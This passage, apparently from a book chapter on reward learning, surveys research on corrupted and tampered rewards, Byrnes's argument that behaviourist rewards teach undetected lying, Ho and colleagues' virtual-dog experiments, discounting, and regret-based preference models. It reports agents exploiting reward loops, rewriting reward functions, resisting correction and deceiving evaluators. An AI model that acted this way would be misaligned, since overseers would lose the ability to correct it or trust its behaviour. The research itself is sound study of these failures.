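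An agent that treats reward as evidence can do just as badly. It may not choose the situation with the highest reward reading, but once it has visited every situation it will almost always have a favourite, and its experience will be consistent with some world where that favourite is the worst choice. De Font-Reaulx's dog could ignore the biscuit from the tin because it knew where the biscuit came from, but this agent has no way to find out where its reward comes from.

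These are worst cases, and an agent with accurate expectations about which readings tend to be false could do much better on average. But false readings may not occur at random. In the boat race and the shower, the agent goes to the faulty situation because the fault makes that situation look good.

### A second opinion

An agent in these examples learns the reward of a situation only by being in it, so when a situation looks better than it is, the agent gets no outside information that could correct the mistake. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider "decoupled feedback", where an agent in one situation can learn about the reward of another. The robot could stand in the kitchen and ask somebody how good it is to stand in the shower, and the faulty sensor would not affect the answer.

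An agent can provably learn the true reward in a finite expected time if, for every situation, it can get either a report from a place known to be safe or reports from more than 2q places, where q is the greatest number of places that distort reports. If at most one place distorts them, reports from three places are enough, because at least two will be right and will agree. If such an agent maximises its estimate of the true reward, its average regret falls to zero over time.

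Careful human evaluations in a secure laboratory could meet the first condition. Stories could meet the second, because an agent can hear one about almost any situation from almost anywhere. An agent in an assistance game learns mainly from what the person does in front of it, so it may get too few reports from elsewhere. Everitt and colleagues construct a case in which such an agent misperceives the person's actions in one situation, wrongly concludes that she prefers that situation, and stays there. This case was harder to construct than one for an ordinary reward-maximiser, which suggests to them that assistance games may be less vulnerable.

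The proof assumes that errors in a report depend on where the agent receives it, not on what it is about. That is reasonable for a sensor that gives wrong readings when wet, but not for a person who has misunderstood the task, because she will give the same wrong answer in the kitchen, in the laboratory and in her stories. The assumption also does not cover an agent that can intimidate her wherever she is.

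Where such feedback is unavailable, Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random among the options whose observed reward is above a threshold. Its regret is at most about 0.06 per step if it can stay where it likes, good options are plentiful, and no more than one option in a thousand is corrupt. Under these conditions, the agents that always go to their favourite option can lose nearly 1 per step. The general version of quantilisation has to estimate the value of every possible policy, and they describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

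### Judging plans by the present reward function

Better feedback does not stop an agent from replacing the reward signal it maximises. A designer can add a punishment for tampering, but Everitt and Hutter point out that the hacked reward will override it. An ordinary agent predicts the rewards it will receive and chooses the plan with the highest return. Everitt and Hutter propose changing how the agent plans.

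Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, describe an alternative called current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. The agent predicts what will happen and scores each predicted step with its present reward function, even if that function will have changed by then. Suppose a robot's function gives 1 for each day the house is clean, and the robot considers rewriting the function to give 1 every day and then never cleaning again. An ordinary agent, which maximizes the reward it expects to receive, predicts 1 a day and approves the plan. A current-RF agent predicts a dirty house, scores it 0 with its present function and rejects the plan.

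This remedy answers the objection that an agent will want to rewrite its reward function, but it requires a function that the agent can apply to imagined futures. A person pressing a reward button does not supply one. The agent could try to infer the function from the rewards she has given, but if some of those may be false, it can conclude little, as the results on corrupted rewards show. Designers who adopt this remedy therefore have to replace direct human reward with a written or learned function.

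The function may also be wrong, and the agent will still pursue it. If the function scores what a camera shows, the agent can raise its score by pointing the camera at a clean corner. Correcting the function is also difficult, because an agent that understands that its future self will follow the new function has a reason to resist the change, like the fitness agent that prevents complaints because they would alter its weights. Everitt and Hutter describe a version that plans as though it would always follow its present policy. This version has no reason to resist correction, but it also has no reason to protect its reward function from hackers, and any helper agents it builds may keep pursuing the old function.

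They would combine this version with a reward model that keeps learning from people. In their example, an AI governs a city according to preferences that residents submit online, and discovers that it can submit preferences itself. If it judges every plan by the current reward model, submitting false preferences later can't raise a plan's score, so it has no direct reason to submit them. The drawback is that it also ignores corrections it expects. If it knows that people object to stealing but the reward model has not yet learned this, it may steal until somebody corrects it.

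### Rewards that depend on more than behaviour

Byrnes would put more of the effort into the reward function itself. Almost every reward function in the research literature is what he calls "behaviourist", meaning it depends on what the agent outwardly does and not on what it is thinking. He argues that, under such a function, punishing an agent for lying is the same as punishing it for getting caught. Suppose every lie adds 0.2 to an agent's reward, and getting caught subtracts 1. If people detect half its lies, each lie changes its reward by 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 on average, so it learns to be honest. If it becomes good enough at lying that they detect only one in ten, each lie adds 0.1 on average.

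Byrnes takes humans as evidence that other kinds of reward function are possible. People can feel rewarded just by thinking, for example when they realise that a confusing remark an hour ago was a compliment. Somebody who does a good deed alone can feel proud by imagining how her friends would react. Byrnes suspects that the brain calculates some of its rewards from a crude reading of its own thoughts, which may help explain why many people follow norms when nobody is watching. Designers might do something similar with interpretability, the study of what a neural network's internal activity represents.

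He presents this as a research programme, and his account of the brain still needs much experimental evidence. A reward based on thoughts would still be a signal, so an agent that planned to maximise it might learn to think whatever the function rewards, or interfere with the part of the system that reads its thoughts.

Byrnes doesn't assume that agents will plan for reward in this way. Many people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though they know taking it would be highly rewarding. Some people with an opioid addiction take naltrexone, which in effect changes their reward function to match their values. But Byrnes points out that a programmer would find it much harder to predict an agent that edited its reward function to suit its own values.

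If trained agents don't plan for reward, Cohen's argument and the calculation about seizing the button don't apply to them. Everitt and colleagues' first theorem still applies, because it covers every possible policy, whatever the agent's goal. Byrnes's point about lying also still applies, because undetected lies earn reward during training whether or not the agent thinks about reward. The agent that only seemed to grasp the object did not need to plan any deception. The people judging it approved of what they saw, and training strengthened the behaviour that produced it.

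## What people mean when they reward or punish a learner

A person who gives biscuits as payment needs a learner that tries to earn as many as it can. If she gives them to mean "that was right", such a learner may pace up and down outside a door to collect more biscuits instead of going in. So it helps to know what people mean by their feedback before choosing how an algorithm should use it. Researchers have mostly studied this by asking volunteers to train a simulated animal or robot and recording each reward.

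The dog, the path and the garden come from the most thorough of these studies, which Ho and colleagues published in 2019. In three sets of experiments with more than 700 volunteers, they tested whether teachers use rewards and punishments as reinforcement or as communication. Reinforcement means giving incentives to a learner that will try to collect rewards. Communication means giving signs from which a learner can work out the behaviour the teacher wants.

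### Two learners in one yard

Ho and colleagues defined two kinds of learner and asked which kind people's feedback could teach, rather than modelling the teachers directly. One kind, the maximising learner, treats the teacher's feedback, f, as reward and takes the action with the highest expected return.

The inferring learner keeps a list of policies π\* that the teacher might have in mind and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then gives each action the score

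score(s, a) = the sum of P(π\* | history) over every π\* that chooses a in s,

and takes the action with the highest score. For the update, it needs to know how likely each piece of feedback is. Feedback runs from −1 for an electric shock to +1 for a biscuit, with a scolding at −0.5 and praise at 0.5, and the learner assumes that

P(f | action correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−βf))

P(f | action wrong) = 1/(1 + e^(βf)).

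When β is 2, as in the experiments, praise multiplies the odds that the action was correct by e (about 2.7), a biscuit multiplies them by e² (about 7.4), and silence leaves them unchanged.

Positive reward cycles distinguish the two hypotheses because they harm only one of these learners. Ho and colleagues prove that if a loop brings a higher return than the route the teacher wants, and her feedback stays the same, a maximising learner will not settle on her route. Such a learner ends up with the policy that has the highest return. Someone who believes she is rewarding a maximiser therefore has a reason to avoid loops, and to remove one if the dog starts using it, while someone who is sending messages does not.

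### One step at a time

The first experiment measured feedback for every possible move. Ho and colleagues collected usable data from 39 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each participant watched 24 dogs of different colours take one step each and responded to every step by moving a slider between shock and biscuit.

A loop tempts a dog only if the dog thinks the praise makes up for the scolding. When the researchers asked participants what a dog would prefer, 35 of the 39 chose two scoldings and four words of praise over nothing. By their own answers to such questions, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that the dog would want to repeat. This count doesn't depend on assumptions about the discount factor or how many words of praise cancel a punishment.

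Ho and colleagues also treated the slider positions as numerical rewards and calculated the policy that would maximise them. With γ at 0.99, that policy revisited a tile for 38 of the 39 teachers. This test is stricter in one respect, because a loop can give a net positive reward and still be worth less than going home.

They had predicted one loop, the six-step circuit along most of the path and back through the garden. A teacher who gave +1 for each right step and −1 for each wrong one would give a net reward of 2 per lap. The participants gave a net reward of 1.20 per lap on average.

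The slider mixed typical incentives, such as a biscuit, with typical messages, such as "Good dog!" In a follow-up with 80 people, half used a scale with only physical feedback (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and half used a scale with only scolding and praise. By the same test of their own preferences, 36 of 40 people created loops with the physical scale and 35 of 40 with the verbal one, so people apparently used biscuits much as they used words.

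### Praise for being in the right place

The teachers differed in ways the average doesn't show. When Ho and colleagues grouped them by their feedback, 15 rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the communication hypothesis predicts. Another 16 rewarded the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even if it was walking away from the house, and punished it for stepping into the garden. The remaining eight fitted neither pattern.

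The researchers had not predicted the second pattern, which they call state training. Most of these teachers had understood the task, since 11 of the 16 mentioned going to the house when asked beforehand what the dog should learn. The teachers may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first and the direction later. Or they may have assumed that the dog could already tell the path from the garden and could learn a rule about each.

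Rewarding places creates an even simpler loop, because a maximiser can walk back and forth on the path and earn praise in both directions. It can also confuse the inferring learner. Suppose the teacher praises the dog once for going forward from a path tile and once for going back. The two praises favour different actions by the same amount, so the learner can't tell which action is correct. At the last tile, a biscuit for going into the house and praise for turning back favour going in by only e²/e, about 2.7 to 1. A teacher who means "this is a good place to be" needs a learner that expects messages about places.

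The boundary between the groups is also somewhat unclear. Ho and colleagues' 2015 version used a different measure of similarity and found two groups of 17 people, with five people left over. Only one person in that analysis gave feedback in the way that would suit a maximiser.

### A dog that improves

A teacher might create loops at first and remove them once the dog improves, as Skinner did when he withdrew early rewards. To test this, Ho and colleagues gave each of 37 people a single dog to train over eight "game days". The dog made the same moves for everyone, regardless of the feedback. It wandered at random for two days, improved, and walked the path perfectly on days 6 and 7. On day 8 it walked the six-step loop.

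Nobody rated the dog as completely unresponsive, so the deception seems to have worked. Rewards for correct steps fell a little each day, but the reward for the loop on day 8 still averaged 0.67. In the 2015 analysis, 24 of the 37 people gave the loop a net reward.

A teacher may need to see more than two days of perfect performance before they stop giving rewards, so another 41 people trained a dog that performed perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop.

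| What the teachers had seen | Teachers | Average pay for the loop | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps by separate dogs | 39 | +1.20 | 0.83 to 1.61 |
| One dog, after two perfect days | 37 | +0.67 | 0.31 to 1.06 |
| One dog, after seven perfect days | 41 | +0.19 | −0.17 to 0.55 |

The last average is indistinguishable from zero, which is the best evidence in the paper for the reinforcement hypothesis, since a teacher who meant to reward the dog would eventually stop rewarding intermediate steps. Ho and colleagues reply that she could have stopped much sooner. They also point out that the experiment tested only one loop, and that people still rewarded the correct intermediate steps at about 0.43 on the same day, close to ordinary praise.

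Fading rewards also fit the communication hypothesis. Once a dog has understood, repeating the message adds little, and an inferring learner of the kind Ho and colleagues defined loses nothing when the teacher stops giving feedback. The experiment doesn't show whether teachers gave fewer rewards to wean the dog off them or because they thought it had understood.

### A dog that exploits the praise

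In the third set of experiments, the learner responded to the feedback. Ho and colleagues ran three studies with 180 people each, and each person trained one of six learning programs for ten game days. A day ended when the learner reached the house or took ten steps. The researchers told participants that their bonus would depend on how well the learner later did on its own.

Two programs were inferring learners. One began with all 2,592 possible policies equally likely, and the other considered only the 398 that would make sense if each tile were good, bad or neutral. The remaining four programs were maximisers. Two of them learned the value of each move by trial and error, while two had a map of the yard and planned ahead. In each pair, one program started with neutral expectations and the other with high expectations, which made it more likely to try moves it had not yet made.

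To check whether ten days were enough, the researchers simulated 1,000 teachers for each program and each of two fixed strategies. An incentive strategy gave a high reward for entering the house by the path and moderate punishments for entering the garden or walking backwards. It eventually taught all six programs, so the volunteers could have succeeded with any learner by using it. The other strategy, praising every correct step, worked mainly for the inferring programs.

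In the first study, people taught all six programs to stay on the path, but only the inferring learners learned to complete the task reliably. The maximisers stayed outside, repeating a loop that earned them praise. Maximisers that were better at finding reward were more likely to find this loop, so the volunteers had less success with them. The planners did worse than the trial-and-error learners, and maximisers with high expectations did worse than those with neutral ones.

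People also did not cut the rewards that the learner was exploiting. On average, they rewarded intermediate correct steps about as much for maximisers as for inferring learners, and they gave the planners slightly more than the trial-and-error learners. The dogs in this study made a random move one time in five, which could have hidden what they were doing. When Ho and colleagues removed the random moves, people still did not reduce the rewards, and they gave maximisers slightly more for the later steps on the path.

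The third study replaced the dog with Alex, an imaginary four-year-old who had to cross a wooden floor to the bathroom without dirtying a white carpet. People could respond with anything from harsh scolding to high praise. They again had more success with the inferring learners and did not detectably reward the maximisers less.

### Messages or badly designed incentives?

A positive reward cycle doesn't prove that the teacher meant the rewards as a message. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create such cycles by mistake. Randløv and Alstrøm meant their rewards as incentives for the bicycle program, and it still rode in circles. An ordinary dog owner could likewise mean her rewards as incentives and fail to see which behavior she was rewarding.

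The third set of experiments makes this less likely, because people could watch the learner turn back at the door and had money at stake. But they had at most 100 steps to work out why it was turning back, and they may have persisted with a bad incentive because they hadn't found the fault in it.

I think the experiments are strong evidence that, at least in tasks like this one, an algorithm that maximises reward well will often learn the wrong thing if it treats untrained people's feedback as reward. This matters to anyone designing a learning algorithm. The experiments are weaker evidence about what the teachers had in mind, which has to be inferred from the pattern of the feedback and from other kinds of study.

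People can use rewards and punishments as both messages and incentives. Ho and colleagues note that it would be odd for praise and scolding to be arbitrary signals, since nobody would expect a teacher to use shocks for "right" and biscuits for "wrong". A biscuit may work as a message to a dog partly because the dog likes biscuits.

### Feedback about the future

A much earlier project collected feedback outside the laboratory. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes a program that ran in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community, and learned from its users when and how to act. Over five months, 254 users gave it 3,171 rewards and punishments, an average of about a dozen each.

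In *Social is special* (2017), Ho and colleagues cite this work for the observation that people often withdraw feedback once the learner has succeeded. To a maximiser, the end of praise means that the action no longer pays, so the learned behaviour erodes. The user may have meant only that there was nothing left to correct. (She may also have become bored with Cobot, which would look the same in the record.)

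In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Andrea Thomaz, Cynthia Breazeal and colleagues studied how people with no training in the subject taught a simulated robot a new task. These people used the reward channel both to judge what the robot had just done and to guide what it would do next.

For example, suppose the dog has stepped into the garden and now turns its head towards the path. Its owner says "Good boy!" to encourage it to come back. An algorithm that credits the last completed action will reinforce the step into the garden. Both of Ho and colleagues' learners would make this mistake because they treat feedback as a response to the action just taken. Their volunteers gave feedback only after each completed step, so the experiments would not have revealed how often people try to encourage the next step.

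People also gave the simulated robot more positive than negative feedback. Ho and colleagues found no such bias in their first experiment, where the average slider position was almost exactly neutral. The tasks may explain the difference, since Ho's volunteers had to judge every possible move, including the wrong ones. This difference is a reason not to build an algorithm around a fixed ratio of praise to scolding.

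The project page for this work, MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, adds that people changed their reward strategy as they better understood how the robot worked. It recommends that a robot reveal its intentions, for instance by looking at the object it plans to use, so that people can teach it better. Ho and colleagues' volunteers, by contrast, kept rewarding the maximisers' loops, possibly because a dog walking back along a path gives little sign of why it is doing so.

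### Feedback about improvement

What people mean by praise can also depend on the learner's history, as MacGlashan and colleagues found with their mediocre dogs. A teacher can adjust her feedback this way only if she tracks how good the learner is. Ho and colleagues' improving dogs provide some evidence that people do this. People's daily ratings of the dog's ability closely followed its true probability of choosing correctly, with an average correlation of 0.95 in the shorter experiment.

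After the dog had followed the path perfectly for seven days, people still gave 0.43 for the intermediate steps. This praise should have disappeared by then if feedback measured only an action's advantage, as the COACH algorithm assumes. Perhaps people weren't sure that the dog had mastered the task, or perhaps they praised it partly for improving and partly for being right. COACH's assumption describes the direction of the change in praise better than its size.

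### Punishment as a message

*Punishment* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2020) summarises four experiments that tested more directly what people think feedback is for. People expected a punishment that cost the offender nothing but conveyed a clear message to be as effective as one that imposed a cost, and in some situations they preferred it. They readily looked for the message in a punishment, and they expected an offender to learn more when the message was easier to infer.

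These findings fit badly with the idea that people see punishment only as a way to make an act less worthwhile. But they mostly concern what people expect to work, and a harmless reprimand might be easier to ignore than the person giving it expects. In earlier studies that Ho and colleagues cite in their 2019 paper, people who punished someone for wronging them were satisfied only if the offender signalled that he understood why he was being punished.

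People can also draw different conclusions from the same punishment. *What people learn from punishment* proposes that observers jointly infer how wrong the act was and what motivated the authority who punished it. MIT's *Learning from punishment* describes how Radkani and colleagues tested this with stories about imaginary societies. They asked participants how wrong an act was and how just, selfish or biased the authority was, both before and after the authority punished someone. Participants' initial beliefs affected how much the punishment changed their minds.

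In the yard example, this would mean that the dog learns less about grass from being scolded for stepping on it if it already thinks its owner scolds it for everything. Ho and colleagues' inferring learner can't account for this because it assumes a fixed relation between feedback and correctness.

### Why people might teach this way

*Social is special* offers a theoretical reason for people to prefer messages, based on the difference between reward and value. An animal alone in a forest finds honey rewarding and bee stings punishing, but it has to learn the value of each path by walking it. A teacher may already know which path leads to the honey. If she uses feedback to convey a path's value, the learner can adopt what she knows without repeating her experience.

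Incentives are a roundabout way for a teacher to convey what she means, because she also has to cancel any loops her rewards create, in which the learner can repeat the same actions to keep collecting reward. In a long task, she would have to foresee many such loops.

A learner who treats rewards and punishments as messages can also learn more from each one. Suppose a mother scolds a toddler for climbing onto a chair. If he treats the scolding as merely an unpleasant consequence, he learns only that climbing onto this chair gets him scolded. If he asks why she objected, he may realise that he could climb from the chair to the kitchen counter and reach a shiny knife, and conclude that she doesn't want him to do any of it. Similarly, if a father praises his daughter for sharing a toy, she can take it that sharing is worth doing and keep sharing when he leaves the room, whereas a child who shared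 only for praise would have no reason to continue.

Ho and colleagues support this with evidence that children do continue a behavior after the rewards for it stop. In a 2011 experiment they cite, children received stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. Three months after the rewards ended, they were still eating more of it than children who had only been offered it. The children may have inferred that the vegetable was worth eating. They may also have eaten more of it while the rewards lasted and come to like the taste.

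The theory also predicts that animals with less ability to infer intentions will rarely teach by reward and punishment. Ho and colleagues find few clear cases. One of the closest is the female cowbird, whose wing stroke in response to a male's song leads him to sing that song more often. Ho and colleagues accept that such teaching may be hard to observe in the wild. They also accept that scientists have seldom tested the proposed mechanisms directly on human reward and punishment. Most of their evidence about children comes from studies of imitation.

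### From the virtual yard to other learners

Ho and colleagues' teachers were all online workers training imaginary learners, usually for a few minutes and on nine tiles. They could give as much feedback as they liked, whereas real owners run out of biscuits and get tired. The learners also had no wishes of their own. A real dog may want to go indoors because it is cold, and that wish could outweigh the praise it would get for pacing.

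Ho and colleagues think it likely that children and dogs take feedback as communication, because both are good at obtaining rewards, yet people often succeed in teaching them. They also mention experiments in which dogs, unlike wolves, responded to human signals such as eye contact. But a dog could also stop repeating a rewarded loop because it was full or wanted to go indoors, without inferring anything from the feedback. Ho and colleagues leave open whether parents create loops that their children exploit.

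Much of the evidence also comes from overlapping teams. Ho is an author of the path-and-garden experiments, the theory in *Social is special*, MacGlashan's study and Sarin's work on punishment. The work on Cobot and the simulated robot is more independent, and it also supports the view that people don't use reward the way a standard algorithm assumes. Its results are less consistent with the idea that each reward labels the last action as right or wrong.

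Ho and colleagues did not tell their volunteers that they were training an artificial intelligence, and people might treat a program differently from a dog or a child. The feedback can also take a different form. Someone who ranks two finished answers from a language model judges each answer as a whole and cannot praise the same step over and over. So even if she is sending a message, she may not create the kind of loop that trapped the maximisers in the yard.

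## What goes wrong when the algorithm assumes the wrong meaning

In Ho and colleagues' experiment, volunteers training virtual dogs kept praising the steps they thought were right, and the dogs programmed to maximise praise kept collecting it. An engineer can't count on untrained people to praise differently, but she can choose how the algorithm uses their praise. Even settings that look like technical details contain assumptions about what people mean. These include how heavily the agent discounts later rewards, whether the task has an end, and how a model turns people's comparisons into scores.

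### Adding up praise

When a program supplies the reward, designers rarely set the discount factor γ below 0.9. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone were the first to point out that researchers who trained agents on human reward had consistently discounted the future more heavily than that. Some had used 0.7 or 0.75. One team had used 0.99, but its agent acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 13 per cent of its full value. TAMER, Knox and Stone's own method, set γ to 0.

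Their explanation starts from people's tendency to give more positive reward than negative. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill, 45 did this, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game praised more than they punished.

When people give so much praise, at least one loop of actions is likely to bring the agent a net gain. Without discounting, no reward for finishing the task can outweigh repeating that loop forever. Even with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, a loop that earns 0.5 per step is worth about 50.

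Knox and Stone tested this with the feedback of 19 people who had trained the car. For each person, they used a model's predictions of that person's feedback as the reward for a new agent. The car had to go back and forth between two hills until it reached the top of one, and an attempt ended after 400 steps if it had not. The agents ended up with the worst possible performance under all 19 models when γ was 1, and under 18 of them when γ was 0.99.

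Under every model, these agents earned more predicted praise per attempt with γ at 1 than with γ at 0. But they drove well only at first and got worse with practice. Knox and Stone watched five of them and saw each one repeating a circuit.

The people in that experiment had trained agents that considered only the next reward, and they might have given different feedback to an agent that also considered later rewards. Knox and Stone therefore asked 42 people to train a robot in a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 steps. Each person's robot used one of five discount factors, from 0 to 1, throughout the training. Robots with a discount factor of 0 were significantly more likely to reach the goal all five times than robots with a discount factor of 0.9 or 1. Each group had only seven to ten people, and the difference between 0 and 0.7 was too small to detect.

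In each group, the robots that never reached the goal had received more reward relative to punishment than the robots that did. Some trainers seem to have adapted. When γ was 0.99 or 1, most trainers punished more than they rewarded, and one trainer with γ at 0.9 reported that only the punishment key worked. Ho and colleagues' volunteers had not cut their rewards in this way. Yet 35 of the 42 trainers left at least one loop that gave the robot a net gain, including half of those who mostly punished.

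### A task that never ends

An agent with γ set to 0 avoids the loops, but it learns which moves its trainer likes without learning the goal those moves serve, so it cannot find another route if its usual one stops working.

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, tried removing the end of the task instead. Finishing cuts an agent off from further praise, which makes it a kind of penalty. In their version, a robot that reached the goal went back to the start and kept earning reward.

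The four-cell corridor used earlier to explain shaping shows why this helps. With γ at 0.9, pacing forever was worth 5.26 and walking to the goal only 2.71. If entering the goal returns the agent to the start, an agent that always walks forward earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10, so going to the goal repeatedly is worth more than pacing.

Knox explains in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that adding the same amount to every reward, as a generous trainer might, leaves the best policies unchanged if, from each situation, every possible course of action lasts the same number of steps. Tasks that never end meet this condition, as do tasks that always stop after a fixed time. In a typical task that ends at a goal, the extra amount can change the best policy, because the agent can collect it more often by taking longer.

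Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment in the endless version, with 20 to 23 people for each discount factor γ. The robots now did about equally well with every γ below 1, and the group with γ = 0.99 was the most successful.

The far-sighted robots had also learned more about the goal. Knox and Stone placed the successfully trained robots in ten cells away from the best route, some of which they might never have visited. With γ at 0.99, 18 of 19 robots reached the goal from all ten. When an obstacle blocked the usual route, 9 of those 19 found another way, compared with one robot with γ at 0.9, one with γ at 1, and none with γ below 0.9. The discount factor may not explain the whole difference, because the robots may have explored different parts of the grid during training.

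This remedy worked in a grid so small that the algorithm could revise its estimate for every cell about 40 times between moves. In a large task, an agent has to concentrate its revisions on situations it could soon reach. When Knox and Stone tried an algorithm of this kind in the same grid, the median time before a robot first reached the goal rose from 70 steps to 250. They suspect praise was again responsible. All the estimates started at 0, and praise raised the ones the algorithm revised most often, so the robot preferred familiar cells to ones it had not tried.

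### Which of two clips is better

When people compare finished pieces of behaviour, the algorithm needs an assumption about what they are comparing. Most systems assume that people compare the total reward in each piece. If the totals are G₁ and G₂, the probability that someone prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = 1/(1 + e^−(G₁ − G₂)).

Suppose the dog gets a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the house. In one video clip it takes two steps towards the house, and in another it takes two steps away. The total reward is −2 in both clips, so the formula predicts that people will choose between them at random. Most people would presumably choose the clip in which the dog walks towards the house.

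In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) favour the assumption that people compare regret, which here means how far the dog's choices fell short of the best ones available. A step towards the house has no regret, while a step away has a regret of 2 because it uses up one step and leaves the dog one step further away. The bad clip therefore has a regret of 4. Replacing the totals in the formula with the negative of each clip's regret gives a 98 per cent chance that a person prefers the good clip.

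For a clip in which chance plays no part, regret is

regret = value of the starting situation − (total reward in the clip + value of the final situation).

The formula therefore accounts for where the dog began and where it ended up. When chance plays a part, the full version of the model removes the effect of luck, so a good decision with an unlucky result still has no regret.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), by several of the same researchers, had already compared the two assumptions using real people's choices. The regret model gave those choices a higher probability and needed fewer of them to learn from. The change in a situation's value from the start to the end of a clip also helped explain preferences in ways that total reward did not. This is good evidence that total reward doesn't fully explain people's preferences. Knox and colleagues claim only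 that regret describes those preferences better, not that it describes everyone's.

### A constant that the comparisons can't reveal

Suppose people compare clips by regret, but the algorithm assumes they compare them by total reward. The algorithm fits a score to each step so that the clip with the higher total is usually the one people prefer. The best-fitting scores are the steps' advantages under the best policy, because a clip's regret is minus the sum of its advantages. The algorithm treats these scores as rewards and trains an agent to collect as much as possible.

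With perfectly accurate scores, this mistake does no harm. The best action in any situation has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative advantage, so an agent gets the highest possible total, 0, by choosing the best action every time. Potential-based shaping gives the same reward when the potentials are the true values. In Knox and colleagues' simulations, agents learned faster from such scores than from the true reward, even when the scores were estimates.

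The estimated scores can still be wrong by the same amount at every step. Adding the same number to every step's score changes the totals of two equally long clips equally, so the difference between them stays the same and the comparisons can't show what that number should be.

For example, an agent might be in a corridor three steps from its goal, with a reward of −1 for each step and no discounting of future rewards. A step forward then has an advantage of 0, and a step back has an advantage of −2. The table shows these scores with three different constants added. All three sets of scores fit the comparisons equally well.

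| Constant added | Step forward | Step back | One step forward and one back | Straight to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| +1.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +1 | +4.5 |
| −3 | −3 | −5 | −8 | −9 |

With 1.5 added, an agent that goes straight to the goal gets 4.5 and then nothing more. An agent that steps forward and back gains 1 per lap, so it has earned more after five laps and can continue indefinitely. Adding any constant above 1 produces a loop like this.

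A negative constant penalizes every step, which favors ending the task sooner. This is harmless in this corridor because the task can end only at the goal. But suppose there is a ditch beside the first cell, and falling in ends the task with an advantage of −5. With −3 added, the fall scores −8 and the walk to the goal scores −9, so the agent chooses the ditch.

An agent that chose the highest-scoring action in each situation would avoid both problems, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change their order. In 1,080 simulated runs on 90 small grids, Knox and colleagues compared this agent with one that maximised total score. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, Knox and colleagues could predict which would do better from the sign of the most rewarding loop's total and whether the best behaviour in that grid was to finish or to keep going. In the other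 two, both agents performed close to the best possible.

The algorithm can learn the constant if the clips continue after the goal. For example, one clip shows the agent entering the goal and then doing nothing for two steps, and another shows it taking three steps forward in a longer corridor. The designer fixes the score of doing nothing at 0. Neither clip contains a mistake, so a person who compares regret has no preference. But with a constant of 1.5, the first clip totals 1.5 and the second 4.5, so the algorithm would wrongly predict that people prefer the second. The totals are equal only if the constant is 0.

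In Knox and colleagues' simulations, including such steps moved the highest score in each situation closer to 0, though not all the way. The effect on the agents' performance is less clear, because the paper's text and a chart caption contradict each other about which kind of agent benefited. A program that followed the regret model generated all the preferences, so the results show what would happen if people compared regret exactly as the model assumes.

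### Scores for a language model's answers

Developers have used the total-reward assumption to train several language models, including ChatGPT and Llama 2. This training treats a whole answer as one action, even though the model produces it piece by piece.

In the systems Knox and colleagues examined, training treats each answer in a conversation as though nothing came after it, which amounts to setting γ to 0. This would be an odd choice if the scores were rewards in the usual sense, because an early answer can affect how well the rest of the conversation goes. But if the scores are advantages, it makes sense, since the rater has already allowed for what is likely to follow. The code is the same under either interpretation, which Knox and colleagues think may help explain why the method works so well despite an assumption that fits people poorly.

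The interpretation starts to matter when developers want an assistant to plan over a whole conversation. If they add up the same scores across all its answers, the unknown constant matters again because it is added once per answer. The assistant could then increase its total by prolonging the conversation if the constant is positive, or by cutting it short if the constant is negative. Under the total-reward assumption, comparisons of single answers also can't show which discount factor to use, because a single answer has no later rewards to discount. Knox and colleagues would prefer an algorithm that learns a reward function from regret, but they note that this is still difficult for models this large.

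### Means mistaken for ends

Someone who orders vegetables instead of ice cream might prefer the taste, or she might dislike vegetables and want to be healthy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use this example to explain why an assistant needs to know her reason. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes them, but if she wants to be healthy, it could look for a healthier ice cream.

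The mistake here is treating a situation's value as its reward. A doorstep is valuable to a dog that wants to be in the house because it leads inside, but the dog may not enjoy standing there. An agent rewarded for being in valuable situations can do very badly, even if value makes up only a small part of its reward.

Marklund and colleagues prove this for a task with three situations, which the dog can illustrate. The dog earns a reward of 100 when it enters the house, and its owner then puts it back in the garden. It wanders for 100 steps on average before it finds the doorstep again. Each step in the garden earns 0, and each step on the cold doorstep earns −1. A full round takes about 102 steps and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. A dog that stays on the doorstep earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

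Suppose a reward model gives the doorstep 5 instead of −1, because people like to see the dog there. A full round then earns 105, or 1.03 per step, while staying on the doorstep earns 5 per step. An agent that maximises the learned reward will therefore stay outside forever. The model still gives the house twenty times as much as the doorstep, but the dog can't be in the house very often.

Being on the doorstep rather than in the garden is worth about 97 in future reward, so a mixture of 97 per cent true reward and only 3 per cent value is enough to keep the dog on the doorstep. Marklund and colleagues identify two features that make a task vulnerable. The agent can't return often to the situation people want, and it can stay in, or keep returning to, a situation that is useful only as a step towards it.

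They find a similar pattern in an earlier experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents to play Atari games using learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The reward model gave high scores for climbing, and the agent stayed on the top rung. In Private Eye, another agent kept moving left and right beneath a window where a suspect was hiding, instead of jumping up to catch him.

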